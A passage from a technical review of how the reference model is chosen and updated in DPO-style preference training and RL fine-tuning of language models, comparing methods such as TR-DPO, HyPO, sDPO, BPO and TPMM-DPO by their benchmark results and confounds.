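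Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, came fairly close to replacing the reference at every step. Their method, TR-DPO, updates the reference during a run, partly to restore the curvature of the loss. They note that the weight returns to 0.5 at each full replacement, and they measured larger gradients when replacements were more frequent. Intervals shorter than 16 steps made both training and generation unstable. With a replacement every 64 steps, a 2.8-billion-parameter model won 29.6% of comparisons against ordinary DPO on a dialogue dataset and lost 51.0%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model did well with an interval of 32 steps, so the safe frequency depends on the model and the data. Because they trained with Adam, larger gradients probably don't fully explain the failures. The loss of restraint is a better explanation,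 though the experiments don't separate the two effects.

### Pairs on which the reference favours the worse answer

Because the weight depends on the relative margin, a pair can lose weight while the policy still gives the worse answer the higher probability. Suppose the reference margin is −8, which makes the worse answer about 3,000 times as likely as the better one. Training raises the policy's margin to −3, where the worse answer is still 20 times as likely. The policy's margin is now 5 nats above the reference's, so with β = 0.1 the weight has fallen to 0.38.

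In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (ICLR 2026), Yuan, Yu and colleagues call this early loss of weight "premature satisfaction". Their correction, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces mref with max(0, mref) and leaves the rest of the loss alone, so it is identical to DPO when the reference favours the better answer. In the example, the reference margin becomes 0, so the policy is 3 nats below it instead of 5 above, and the weight rises to 0.57.

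Pairs with a negative reference margin are common. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) reports that an SFT version of Mistral 7B gave the better answer the higher probability in only 43.5% of UltraFeedback validation pairs. A stronger reference helps only somewhat. Yuan, Yu and colleagues found negative margins on about 45% of the training pairs with a model that had already gone through preference training. Length may account for some of this, since long answers tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, regardless of quality.

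To test the correction alone, Yuan, Yu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on UltraFeedback with DPO and with HyPO. Both methods used the same SFT model as starting weights and reference, the same learning rate and β = 0.01. The policy favoured the better answer on 55.9% of held-out pairs after DPO and 60.4% after HyPO. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 24.3% with DPO and 28.8% with HyPO, and HyPO won 55.9% of direct comparisons with DPO. The team also tried adding a term to DPO that directly raises the probability of the better answer, but the best of five strengths for that term reached only 26.1% on AlpacaEval 2.

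The paper's headline result is larger, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO across its main benchmarks. But that version of HyPO also uses a stronger reference, trained beforehand with another preference method, and requires an extra 10 nats of margin on every pair. For the same Llama 3 model, it reaches 34.7% on AlpacaEval 2, which is 10.4 points more than DPO, and the correction alone accounts for 4.5 of those points.

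It is debatable whether premature satisfaction is a defect. Under the DPO objective, the ideal margin is the reference margin plus the reward difference divided by β. With a one-point reward lead and β = 0.1, a reference margin of −8 gives a target of +2, but a reference margin of −20 gives a target of −10. In the second case, the optimal policy still assigns the worse answer a higher probability, because the penalty for moving further from the reference would outweigh the gain in reward.

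HyPO changes this target as well as the speed of training. If judges split evenly between the two answers in the example, DPO's optimum leaves the margin at −8, while HyPO's optimum is −4 because the correction applies only to labels that contradict the reference. HyPO therefore favors labels over the reference wherever they disagree, which helps if the labels are more reliable. Yuan, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it may amplify noise when a label is wrong and the reference is right.

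The win rates are better evidence for HyPO than the share of correctly ordered pairs. When Liu, Liu and Cohan lowered β from 0.01 to 0.005 in ordinary DPO, Mistral's share rose from 60.5% to 70.4%, but its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 16.3% to 12.4%.

In iterative training, a moving reference already undoes some of the premature satisfaction. If the pair in the example appeared again in round two, it would start with weight 0.5 under a moving reference and 0.38 under a fixed one. Under HyPO it would start at 0.57 with either reference, because both reference margins are negative and HyPO sets them to zero. The choice of reference therefore makes no difference for such pairs. The published experiments use a single pass over fixed pairs, so the gains may not carry over to several rounds.

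### Why logs from different rounds are not comparable

DPO software commonly logs the loss, the implicit rewards of both answers and the reward accuracy. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer has the higher implicit reward. All of these measure the policy relative to the reference, so a new reference changes their baseline.

With β = 0.1, consider a pair whose margin is −8 under π0, −3 after round one and +1 after round two. If π0 is the reference throughout, the gap between the implicit rewards is 0.5 after round one and 0.9 after round two, and the loss falls from 0.47 to 0.34. With a moving reference, the gap is 0.5 and then 0.4, and the loss rises from 0.47 to 0.51. This rise looks like a deterioration, although the policy's margins are the same in both cases.

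Reward accuracy is the share of pairs on which the policy's margin exceeds the reference's, whether or not the policy favours the better answer. After DPO with β = 0.1, Liu, Liu and Cohan's Mistral model had a reward accuracy of 71.8%, but it gave the better answer the higher probability in only 49.5% of pairs. When the reference is updated each round, reward accuracy measures progress since the previous model. A lower figure in round three than in round two may mean only that round three added less, or that its new pairs were harder.

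The same caution applies to published training curves. Kim and colleagues compared two sets of starting weights for their second step, using the model from the first step as the reference in both. The loss began much higher when training started from the SFT model, as the loss formula implies for starting weights that lag behind the reference. They took this as a reason to start from the reference instead, but the initial gap alone is weak evidence of which run will end with the better policy. Pan and colleagues similarly interpret higher pair weights after training as a sign of better data use, although a reference with larger margins raises the pair weights for any given policy.

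To compare rounds, a developer can keep one held-out set of pairs and save each answer's log-probability under every checkpoint, including π0. The developer can use these values to compute the policy's own margin, which needs no reference, and the implicit reward against any checkpoint, with the same β throughout. Implicit rewards from a moving-reference run can be added across rounds, because log(π2/π0) = log(π2/π1) + log(π1/π0). The sum is valid only for the same answers and the same β, and ordinary training logs rarely meet that condition because each round uses new pairs.

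## Choosing between a fixed, a previous and an averaged reference

Several other references are possible between the starting model and the latest checkpoint. They all come from the same chain of training, so they need no outside model. They differ mainly in how closely they follow the policy.

| Reference | Procedure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Use π0 in every round | One pass of π0 over each round's new pairs |
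| Previous round's model | Copy πt into the reference when round t+1 begins | One pass of πt over the new pairs |
| Replacement every τ steps | Copy the current policy into the reference after every τ optimizer steps | A reference in memory, or a new pass over the coming batches at each replacement |
| Running average | After each step, set the reference's parameters to α × policy + (1 − α) × old reference | A reference in memory throughout |
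| Merged checkpoints | Average the parameters of π0 to πt before round t+1 | Storage for every checkpoint, plus training if the weights are learned |
| Random past checkpoint | Draw one of π0 to πt before round t+1 | Storage for every checkpoint |
| Data generator | Use the model that wrote the pair | Little, if the developer saves log-probabilities during sampling |

If the reference stays the same for a whole round, the developer can compute its log-probabilities once and then remove the reference model from memory. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that changing the reference during the run made one pass through UltraFeedback slightly slower than ordinary DPO, by 2.9% when the reference was replaced periodically and 4.0% when it was a running average. Log-probabilities saved during sampling must be computed at temperature 1, because any other temperature defines a different distribution.

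The exact-round calculation shows how far the policy moves from the starting model under each option. Averaging the parameters of similar checkpoints roughly averages their log-probabilities, so it also averages their exponents on the reward. In units of r/β, π0 and π1 have exponents 0 and 1. Their equally weighted average has exponent 0.5, and round two adds 1 to reach 1.5. The third reference averages 0, 1 and 1.5, and round three ends at 1.83. After three rounds, the exponent is therefore 1 with the starting model as reference, 1.83 with the average and 3 with the previous round's model. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the best answer then has a probability of 53%, 77% and 93%, respectively. Using a randomly drawn past checkpoint as the reference gives the same expected exponent as the equally weighted average.

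Most of the experiments below use the same β for every reference, so one reference may outperform another only because that β was wrong for the other.

### Replacing the reference during a run

TR-DPO uses a fixed set of pairs. Its "hard" version replaces the reference every τ steps, as in the table, and its "soft" version uses the running average as the reference. Gorbatovski and colleagues, who proposed the method, motivate both versions with the curvature of the loss, which measures how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move.

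For a single pair with weight w, the second derivative of the loss with respect to β times the relative margin is w(1 − w). It falls from 0.25 at the start, when w is 0.5, to about 0.05 when w is 0.05. The other part of the curvature is proportional to w and also shrinks, so the loss becomes flat as the relative margin grows. DPO often enters a phase where it lowers the probability of both answers in a pair, which moves probability to texts outside the dataset. Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that a model in this phase has difficulty getting out once it reaches the flat region, and that a new reference helps by restoring the curvature.

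This explanation is incomplete. A new reference makes the gradient from each pair larger but doesn't change its direction, which is still the one that widens the margin fastest. The loss still decreases when both answers' probabilities fall, provided the worse answer's falls further.

One test of a moving reference used a toy problem with nine possible sequences of actions and a recurrent network with three hidden units. The network was fine-tuned on three sequences, then trained for 200 epochs on one preference pair, with 100 random seeds. Ordinary DPO moved some probability to the seven sequences outside the pair. When the reference was a running average (α = 0.6) or was replaced every 8 steps, the probability of those seven sequences fell and that of the preferred sequence rose. But preventing this shift can't be the whole reason that a moving reference helps, because KTO, a related method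 that weights losses more heavily than gains, showed no such shift in the toy problem and still improved on a real model. With periodic replacement, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score of Llama 3 8B Instruct trained with KTO rose from 33.1% to 41.3%.

Updating the reference improved DPO most with the base version of Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on UltraChat and then trained on UltraFeedback. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 18.2% with a fixed reference to 27.3% with a running average (α = 0.8) and 27.7% with replacement every 32 steps. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as judge, the score rose from 15.9% to 21.3% and 20.2%, respectively. The gains were smaller for the Instruct model, whose AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 40.3% to 43.5% with the running average and 42.8% with periodic replacement. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 32.6% to 34.7% with the running average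 but fell slightly to 32.4% with periodic replacement.

Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from an earlier paper whose set-up they replicated, so differences in software or training details could account for part of the gap. Their own sweep over τ makes the earlier paper's score of 18.2% for the base model believable. One pass over about 61,000 pairs in batches of 128 lasts about 478 steps, so an interval of 256 steps allows a single replacement, and that run scored 20.3%, not far above the DPO score. Scores rose as replacement became more frequent, reaching 27.7% with 14 replacements, one every 32 steps. But 32 steps and α = 0.8 were the best settings in sweeps on AlpacaEval 2 itself, which makes the reported gains somewhat optimistic.

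The results are less favorable for Pythia, an older family of models. GPT-4 compared TR-DPO with ordinary DPO on dialogue and on summarizing forum posts, using 500 test prompts for each. The table gives TR-DPO's win and loss percentages, and the rest are ties.

| Model | Update | Dialogue, win–lose | Summaries, win–lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | α = 0.6 | 42.4–32.4 | 46.4–41.8 |
| Pythia 2.8B | τ = 512 | 39.8–36.8 | 47.4–42.0 |
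| Pythia 6.9B | α = 0.6 | 35.0–40.6 | 40.0–47.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | τ = 512 | 39.6–37.4 | 49.4–41.0 |
| Pythia 12B | α = 0.6 | 40.0–36.0 | 43.8–45.0 |
| Pythia 12B | τ = 512 | 39.4–34.2 | 42.0–45.6 |

TR-DPO loses four of the twelve comparisons. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the running average loses on both tasks, while periodic replacement wins on both. For DPO, the paper's introduction highlights the largest lead on summaries, 8.4 points with the 6.9-billion-parameter model. With 500 comparisons, the standard error of such a lead is about 4 points. The paper also reports two different leads for the 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogue with τ = 512, 3.0 points in the main table and 7.6 in the sweep.

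The summary results with τ = 512 are hard to attribute to the reference. One pass over the 73,000 summary pairs takes about 573 steps, so the reference is replaced only once, 89% of the way through the run. Training is the same as ordinary DPO until then, and the learning rate has already fallen to about an eighth of its peak when the replacement happens.

### Does a lower β do the same?

If each round is solved exactly, moving the reference has the same effect as dividing β by the number of rounds, so plain DPO with a lower β is the natural baseline. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that it does not match TR-DPO. They trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue with several values of β, measured each policy's KL divergence from the SFT model, and had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10 on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and harmlessness. DPO and TR-DPO scored about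 the same at small divergences. As divergence grew, DPO's scores fell earlier than TR-DPO's, which reached a higher peak.

Comparing quality at equal KL is a good design because it removes the advantage a moving reference gains by letting the policy move further from the SFT model. If moving the reference only weakened regularization, the curves would coincide. Another measurement also suggests that it does more than that. DPO with β = 0.01 and TR-DPO with β = 0.03 ended equally far from the SFT model, but TR-DPO left both the preferred and the rejected answers in the dataset with higher probabilities, which suggests that less probability had shifted to other answers.

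The evidence, though, covers only one small model and 150 prompts, chosen for their provocative content. The team picked α = 0.6 and τ = 512 because those settings had done well on the same quality ratings. TR-DPO's answers were also generally shorter than DPO's at equal KL, which may have affected the ratings. And β is only one way to change how far DPO moves the policy; a lower learning rate or an earlier stop might give a better curve. The experiment makes it plausible that the path matters as well as the distance, but it doesn't settle whether that holds for the Llama models, where the gains were largest.

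The replacement frequency is also hard to transfer between models. Replacing the reference every 64 steps, or about 19 times per run, made results worse for the small Pythia model on dialogue. The best interval for Llama was 32 steps, which amounts to a similar number of replacements, about 14 per run, but produced a large gain.

The running average trained stably up to α = 0.8 and became unstable only at 0.9, which is surprising because its reference follows the policy so closely. With an update after every step, the reference lags the policy by (1 − α)/α steps on average, which is two-thirds of a step for α = 0.6 and a quarter of a step for α = 0.8. Such a short lag should make the running average behave almost like a new reference at every step. Replacing the reference every 32 steps gives an average lag of 15.5 steps, and periodic replacement already became unstable at intervals below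 16 steps. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. Anyone who copies these values should check how often their software applies the update, and can choose α from the intended lag. For example, a lag of 100 steps requires α of about 0.01.

### A moving reference without new answers

Kim and colleagues' method, sDPO, changes the reference only between portions of the existing data. They trained first on about 12,000 pairs from OpenOrca and then on about 60,000 from UltraFeedback, using the first step's model as both the reference and the starting weights for the second step. On their main measure, the average of four multiple-choice benchmarks, the SFT model scored 69.51, DPO on all the data at once scored 72.67, and sDPO scored 74.31.

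The order of the data matters here. Kim and colleagues put the dataset with the higher initial reward accuracy first, so that training would go from easy to hard. When they divided the pairs between the two steps at random, the average was 72.56, slightly below ordinary DPO. This random split is the better test of a moving reference, and it shows no benefit. The gain may come from the order of the datasets alone, or from the order combined with the new reference. Distinguishing these explanations would require an arm that trains on the easy dataset first and keeps the SFT model as the reference throughout.

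Most of the gain came from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. DPO scored 67.90, the random split 67.81 and the easy-to-hard order 72.45. On written answers, the easy-to-hard version scored 68.83 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, compared with 61.02 for DPO. It was only slightly ahead on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, with 7.43 out of 10 compared with 7.35. These two comparisons did not include the random split.

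The random split's lack of benefit doesn't necessarily conflict with TR-DPO's large AlpacaEval gains, because the two used different kinds of tests. On MixEval, a collection of knowledge and reasoning tasks, Gorbatovski and colleagues also found almost no difference for the Llama 3 base model, which scored 71.16 with DPO, 71.06 with a running average and 71.25 with periodic replacement. On MixEval's school mathematics problems, the moving references did worse, scoring 74.2 and 72.0 compared with 78.0 for DPO. So far, moving the reference while training on fixed data has changed how judges rate a model's open-ended answers much more than it has changed the model's scores on knowledge and reasoning tasks.

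### The data generator as reference

When every round samples new answers from the previous model and also uses that model as the reference, the reference is the data generator. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *BPO* that the penalty should keep the policy near the generator, because the pairs carry information only about the kinds of answers the generator writes. A penalty towards the SFT model instead keeps the policy near kinds of answers that the new pairs no longer describe.

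One experiment compared two references for online DPO, using the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with β = 0.1 and sampling new pairs at every step. One arm kept the SFT model as reference and the other used the current generator, with the same number of pairs and three random seeds each. A reward model labelled the pairs and judged the results against human-written texts. On summaries, the win rate was 72.0% for offline DPO, 77.2% for online DPO with the SFT reference and 89.5% with the generator as reference. Switching from the SFT reference to the generator raised online DPO's win rate from 90.6% to 93.5% on helpfulness and from 96.9% to 97.7% on harmlessness.

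This experiment comes close to changing only the reference. The policies differ after the first few updates and so generate different answers, but that is a consequence of the reference, not a separate intervention. The judge is a weakness because the same reward model provided the labels and the final scores, so a policy that exploits its errors would look like a better policy. The higher win rate could also reflect weaker regularization, since a moving reference permits more drift at equal β. No arm combined the SFT reference with a smaller β to test this.

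The proposed explanation, that staying near the generator produces the gain, is also hard to reconcile with the best results in Xu and colleagues' main comparison. Those results come from a setting in which the reference changes at every step, so the penalty no longer restrains the policy, apart from any effect of differences between the adapters described below.

A less extreme setting is more informative about training in rounds. Refreshing the generator and the reference only once, halfway through the run, gave win rates of 80.2% on summaries and 89.1% on helpfulness. These roughly match the win rates of online DPO with the SFT reference, which needs new labels at every step. However, the refresh changes both the answers and the reference compared with offline DPO, and no arm of the experiment refreshes the answers alone.

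Xu and colleagues also tested whether the generator helps simply because it is a better model than the SFT reference, using a fully trained BPO model as a fixed reference for online DPO. The stronger reference did not reliably improve the results, and both fixed-reference arms stayed well below BPO. This makes the quality of the reference an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't rule out weaker regularization.

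The frequent updates made training less stable. With a single LoRA adapter (a small set of trainable parameters added to a frozen model), performance collapsed early in training. Training five adapters together and merging them for use prevented the collapse. Replacing the generator with a running average of the policy did not prevent it at any of five averaging weights between 0.0001 and 0.05. With smaller weights, the average hardly moved and the run behaved like one with a fixed reference.

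### Averages of past checkpoints and noisy labels

A reference that changes more slowly might prevent one bad round from spoiling the next. *TPMM-DPO* merges the parameters of all checkpoints so far and uses the result as the next round's reference. The merging weights are positive and add up to one. A short, separate training stage keeps the checkpoints frozen and adjusts only these weights so that the merged model favors the better answer in each pair. An extra term in the training objective rewards spreading the weight over several checkpoints.

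The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and three rounds with β = 0.1. Each round, a reward model labelled new answers, and the researchers then swapped the "better" and "worse" labels in a random share of pairs. A small GPT-4.1 model compared the trained models' answers with the SFT model's. At the main setting, with labels swapped in 10% of pairs, the win rate with the previous model as reference was 56.8% after the first round, 61.5% after the second and 59.7% after the third. With learned merging, it reached 68.4% after the third round.

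| Labels flipped | Round 1, either method | Round 2, previous model | Round 3, previous model | Round 2, merged | Round 3, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 48.5 | 46.4 |

With clean labels, the previous model works as a reference through all three rounds, with no late drop. With 10% of labels flipped, the drop of 1.8 points is small for a test with 1,000 prompts, where each win rate has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. But on prompts from a different dataset the win rate falls further, from 57.4% to 51.1%, so a real decline is likely. We can learn little from the last two rows about how random errors accumulate, because the labels contain no information about quality when half are flipped,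 and most of them mark the worse answer as better when 70% are flipped. In these cases, a model that gets worse each round is fitting the labels it was given.

The gain from merging doesn't seem to depend mainly on label noise. After three rounds, it is 6.9 points with clean labels, 8.7 with 10% flipped and 5.7 with 30% flipped. Part of the gain comes from averaging itself, since equal weights gave 63.7% with 10% of labels flipped. Learning the weights added another 4.7 points, but it also trains the merged model further on preferences. Without the term that spreads the weights across checkpoints, they collapsed onto a single one, and the result was still 63.0%. So one well-chosen past checkpoint may do about as well as an equal average of all of them.

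No arm keeps the starting model, π0, as the reference. This omission matters because an average that includes π0 pulls the policy back towards π0, and π0 alone would pull it more strongly. The experiments therefore can't show whether merging is better than keeping the reference fixed, or than using the previous model with a larger β. At the 10% setting, rDPO, which corrects the loss for the expected share of flipped labels, reached 65.9%, more than the equal average. If noise is the problem, changing the loss may help as much as changing the reference.

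In *SePPO*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024) compared references, including the initial model, for diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and saved a checkpoint every 30 updates, for seven iterations. With the initial model as reference, scores rose and then fell. With the latest checkpoint, scores fluctuated but ended higher. A randomly drawn past checkpoint performed about as well as the latest one and made training more stable, so they adopted it.

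In that set-up, however, the reference also generates the losing image in every pair, while the winning image comes from a dataset. If the initial model stays as the reference, it keeps generating the losing images even after the policy has changed. The decline may come from these outdated images rather than from the reference's role in the loss. Selecting the reference at random also makes the losing images more varied. The experiment therefore supports mixing checkpoints as a whole procedure, but it can't separate the effect of changing the reference in the loss from the effect of changing the losing images.

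*ADPO* (Wang, 2025) finds that a moving reference helps when labels are noisy, nearly the opposite of *TPMM-DPO*'s conclusion. The experiments used artificial choice problems with four options and small networks, not language models. One setup kept a briefly pretrained reference for 80 epochs, and the other replaced it with the current policy every five epochs. Moving the reference raised the score from 0.702 to 0.780 with heavy random noise, from 0.740 to 0.785 with flipped labels, and from 0.709 to 0.759 with occasional extreme errors. It lowered the score slightly, from 0.706 to 0.698, when the test problems differed from the training problems.

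These scores are hard to compare because the metric depends on the reference. It measures how much probability the best option receives after the reference's log-probabilities are subtracted from the policy's. Immediately after the reference is replaced, it is identical to the policy, so the score is 0.25 for any policy. A score based on the policy's own probabilities would give a fairer comparison.

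Wang also recommends fixed references for learning from a stronger teacher, but the results are mixed. On one simulated robot task, a fixed reference gave a return of 279, compared with 167 for a running average. However, the variation between five runs was larger than this difference, and both returns were less than 4% of the teacher's. On a second task, the fixed reference did much worse, with a return of 177 compared with 856 for the running average.

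### Resets in reinforcement learning

Developers who train reasoning models with reinforcement learning face a similar choice, though the penalty works differently. DPO gives a pair less weight as the policy's margin moves ahead of the reference's. The reinforcement learning objective includes a penalty for the estimated KL divergence from the reference, so the pull back towards an old reference can grow as the policy moves away from it.

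NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long training of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics, code, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. The developers used GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. The KL term increasingly dominated the loss and the updates became smaller, so they occasionally copied the current policy into the reference, usually after validation scores had fallen or stopped improving.

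The penalty could dominate even though β was only 0.0001, because the estimate of the divergence contains the ratio of the reference's probability to the policy's, which grows exponentially with the gap between their log-probabilities. For a sample that is 10 nats less likely under the policy than under the reference, the ratio is about 22,000, which adds about 2.2 to the loss after multiplication by β. A few such samples can outweigh rewards that lie between 0 and 1.

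The first reset provides the clearest evidence for resetting the reference. Training had become unstable and validation scores were falling. The developers reset the reference and continued with the same data and settings, and the scores rose again. But they also cleared the optimizer's running averages, which can affect stability independently of the reference, and they did no comparison runs with neither change or only one of them. Later resets coincided with more changes, including new instruction data, a penalty for unfinished answers and twice as many samples per prompt, so the final gains, such as 14.7 points on mathematics, can't be attributed to the resets alone.

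Another option is to remove the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training reasoning models, does this, arguing that the policy must move far from its initial distribution to learn long chains of reasoning. Its reward comes from checking the final answer, which avoids the errors of a learned reward model. *Scaling Up RL*, from NVIDIA, responds that this argument often applies to base models without prior fine-tuning. Its own model could already write coherent reasoning, and in its experiments a small penalty kept training stable and the answers diverse. With a reliable reward, repeatedly resetting the reference and removing the penalty lead towards the same optimum in theory, so the practical difference is how safely training gets there.

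### Which reference fits which conditions

The starting model is the safer default reference when labels come from an imperfect reward model or judge and the developer wants to limit total change. It gives every round the same objective and requires no decisions about when to update it. If progress is too slow, the first thing to try is a smaller β. A moving reference is worth its added complexity only if it works better than lowering β.

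Using the previous round's model as the reference is easier to justify when an answer key or another source provides reliable labels, because further movement towards high-reward answers is then welcome. The developer should raise β as the number of planned rounds grows, evaluate every checkpoint on held-out prompts, and keep the best one even if it isn't the last. A decline in later rounds is a reason to return to an earlier checkpoint before adding more rounds.

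For one pass over existing pairs, periodically replacing the reference is worth testing if the aim is better open-ended answers, but it is less promising for knowledge or mathematics. The same interval can mean one replacement or twenty, depending on the length of the run, so the developer should plan the number of replacements per run and tune it on prompts not used in the final evaluation. A running average changes the reference more gradually, but the published settings are too inconsistent to copy without checking how far the reference actually lags behind the policy being trained.

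An average of past checkpoints is a reasonable reference when labels are noisy and there is ample storage. Weighting the checkpoints equally is a good first choice because it requires no extra training. The comparison should include a run with the starting model as the reference and, if the label error rate is known, a run with a loss that corrects for label noise.

When a round mixes pairs from several models, for example new answers with some from earlier rounds, using the model that wrote each answer as its reference becomes a separate option. The developer can store each answer's log-probability under that model and use it as the reference value. Xu and colleagues discard each pair after one use, so their experiments don't test such a mixture. The developer should first compare this option with a single common reference in a small trial.

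In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, resetting the reference makes sense when the KL term has grown large and validation scores have stalled. If scores stall while the KL term is still small, the reference is probably not the cause, and the developer should first look at the data, the reward and the variety of sampled answers.

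## Using a different model as reference, or none

The references compared so far are all models that training produces. But any model that assigns probabilities to the answers can serve as the reference, so a developer can also use a stronger existing model or train one for the purpose. Some losses use no reference.

### Borrowing a stronger model

In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with DPO, first with each model as its own reference and then with stronger references. One was a Mistral model fine-tuned on UltraChat, and the other was Tulu 2, which is based on Llama 2. They trained on roughly 64,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each prompt. Each pair used the highest-scoring answer as the better one and a random pick from the other three as the worse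 one. They trained for three passes over the data and kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.

The stronger references were Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2, which shares a base model with the Mistral policy, and Llama 3 70B Instruct. They score 20.55 and 34.40 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Before DPO, the Mistral policy scored 7.57 and the Tulu policy 8.50. The table gives the scores after training, with a dash for each value of β that the team did not try.

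| β | Mistral, own reference | Mistral, Mistral Instruct | Mistral, Llama 3 70B | Tulu, own reference | Tulu, Mistral Instruct | Tulu, Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | 18.74 | 13.29 | – | 7.61 | 9.79 |
| 1 | – | **20.25** | 9.59 | – | **7.85** | **11.17** |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 19.58 | 10.99 | 9.38 | degenerate | 10.31 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | – | – | 9.96 | – | – |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | – | – | **10.46** | – | – |
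| 0.01 | **16.25** | 17.18 | **15.37** | 7.86 | degenerate | 9.16 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | 15.34 | 11.70 | degenerate | degenerate | 3.29 |

When each model served as its own reference, lowering β below the usual 0.1 helped both policies, but only within a narrow range. Tulu did best at 0.02, fell below its score before training at 0.01 and produced degenerate text at 0.005. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model also peaked at 0.02, scoring 5.89, up from 4.82 before training. This sensitivity arises partly because the penalty applies to whole answers, which allows extreme changes to single tokens. As β fell, a small group of tokens moved very far from their reference probabilities. The token that ends an answer lost the most probability, so answers grew longer.

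The stronger references gave mixed results. Mistral Instruct raised the Mistral policy's best score by 4 points, while Llama 3 70B, by far the strongest model involved, lowered it by 0.9. For Tulu, Llama 3 70B was the better reference, adding 0.7 points, while Mistral Instruct left the policy worse than before training.

The run at β = 10 helps explain the 4-point gain. At that value, a pair's weight is close to 1 while the policy's margin is below the reference's, and the weight drops to 0.007 once the policy's margin is half a nat above. Training then does little except raise the policy's margins to those of the reference. A policy that starts identical to its reference would hardly move, but with Mistral Instruct as reference, the policy's score rose from 7.57 to 18.74, most of the way to the best result. The gain therefore looks largely like imitation of a model that Mistral's developers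 had already trained well, and even the best run stayed slightly below that model's 20.55. Someone who can use Mistral Instruct directly gains nothing from this procedure, though it could make sense when the reference is too large to deploy.

### Comparing references at a single β

The best β for the Mistral policy was 0.01 with its own reference and 1.0 with Mistral Instruct, the stronger reference. With β fixed at 0.01, Mistral Instruct would have led by 0.9 points, and with β fixed at 0.1, by 5.6 points. Comparing references at a single β puts some references at a disadvantage, so β needs to be tuned separately for each one.

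The sweep used different β values for different references. The team did not try the stronger references at 0.02 or 0.05, or the models' own references above 0.1. The scores with Llama 3 70B as the Mistral policy's reference also vary erratically with β, which suggests that single runs are noisy and that the best β is uncertain.

Tuning β also reversed the ranking of DPO and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which needs no reference. ORPO had scored 14.7 on the public AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, ahead of Zephyr, a DPO model from the same Mistral base, which scored 13.42 with β = 0.1. When Liu and colleagues reduced β to 0.01, DPO reached 16.25. But they tuned only DPO and used ORPO's leaderboard score, so their comparison is biased towards DPO, whereas the earlier one was biased towards ORPO.

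Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned both DPO and ORPO, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They also gave ORPO a separate SFT stage and its own β, which it normally lacks. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, DPO then scored 26.8 and ORPO 28.3, with standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8 points. The SFT stage mattered more than how either method treated the reference. In a related experiment, ORPO scored 14.8 when it started from the base model and 24.1 after a separate SFT stage, compared with 23.4 for DPO.

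### Does the reference have to resemble the policy?

Liu and colleagues suggest that a stronger reference helps only if it is compatible with the policy, and that compatibility comes from similar architecture or pretraining data. Mistral Instruct shares a base model with the Mistral policy, and Llama 3 comes from the same developer as Llama 2, Tulu's base. The reference and policy can use different tokenizers, as Llama 3 and Tulu do, because DPO compares the total log-probabilities of whole answers.

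Two policies and two references give four combinations, which is very little evidence for a general rule. Only one of the two supposedly compatible combinations produced a clear gain, since Tulu's improvement of 0.7 points is about as large as the sampling error of such scores. The family explanation also groups Llama 3 with Llama 2, although they differ in tokenizer and training data and the Llama 3 reference has ten times as many parameters as the policy. Reference size, post-training style and answer length all varied along with family. The team proposed the explanation after seeing the results and did not measure similarity, noting that the KL divergence between such models is hard to estimate. A proper test would need several references of similar strength at different distances from one policy.

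Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, came closer to that design, with one policy and seven references. The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, and the references came from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Phi families. After training on 5,000 pairs, six of the seven references led to similar accuracy in ranking held-out pairs, regardless of family. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the choice of reference matters little and that a reference mainly keeps the text coherent.

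Their settings would produce that result almost regardless of compatibility. They divided each log-probability by the answer's length and kept β at 0.1. Under this loss, a difference of a full nat per token between two references' margins moves a pair's weight only from 0.50 to 0.52, so the reference had almost no influence on training unless its margins were extreme. Phi-3 Medium, the only reference that did worse, preferred the wrong answers more confidently than any other. The experiment provides little evidence about references at a β where they have real influence.

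The same study tried mixtures of all seven references. The mixtures did no better than most single references on SafeRLHF, and only one of the new mixing methods did better on UltraFeedback. Several also failed numerically on UltraFeedback's longer answers. In theory, a weighted sum of KL penalties towards several models has the same optimum as one penalty towards their normalized geometric mean, so a mixture is equivalent to a single reference that is harder to compute.

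### Training twice from the same weights

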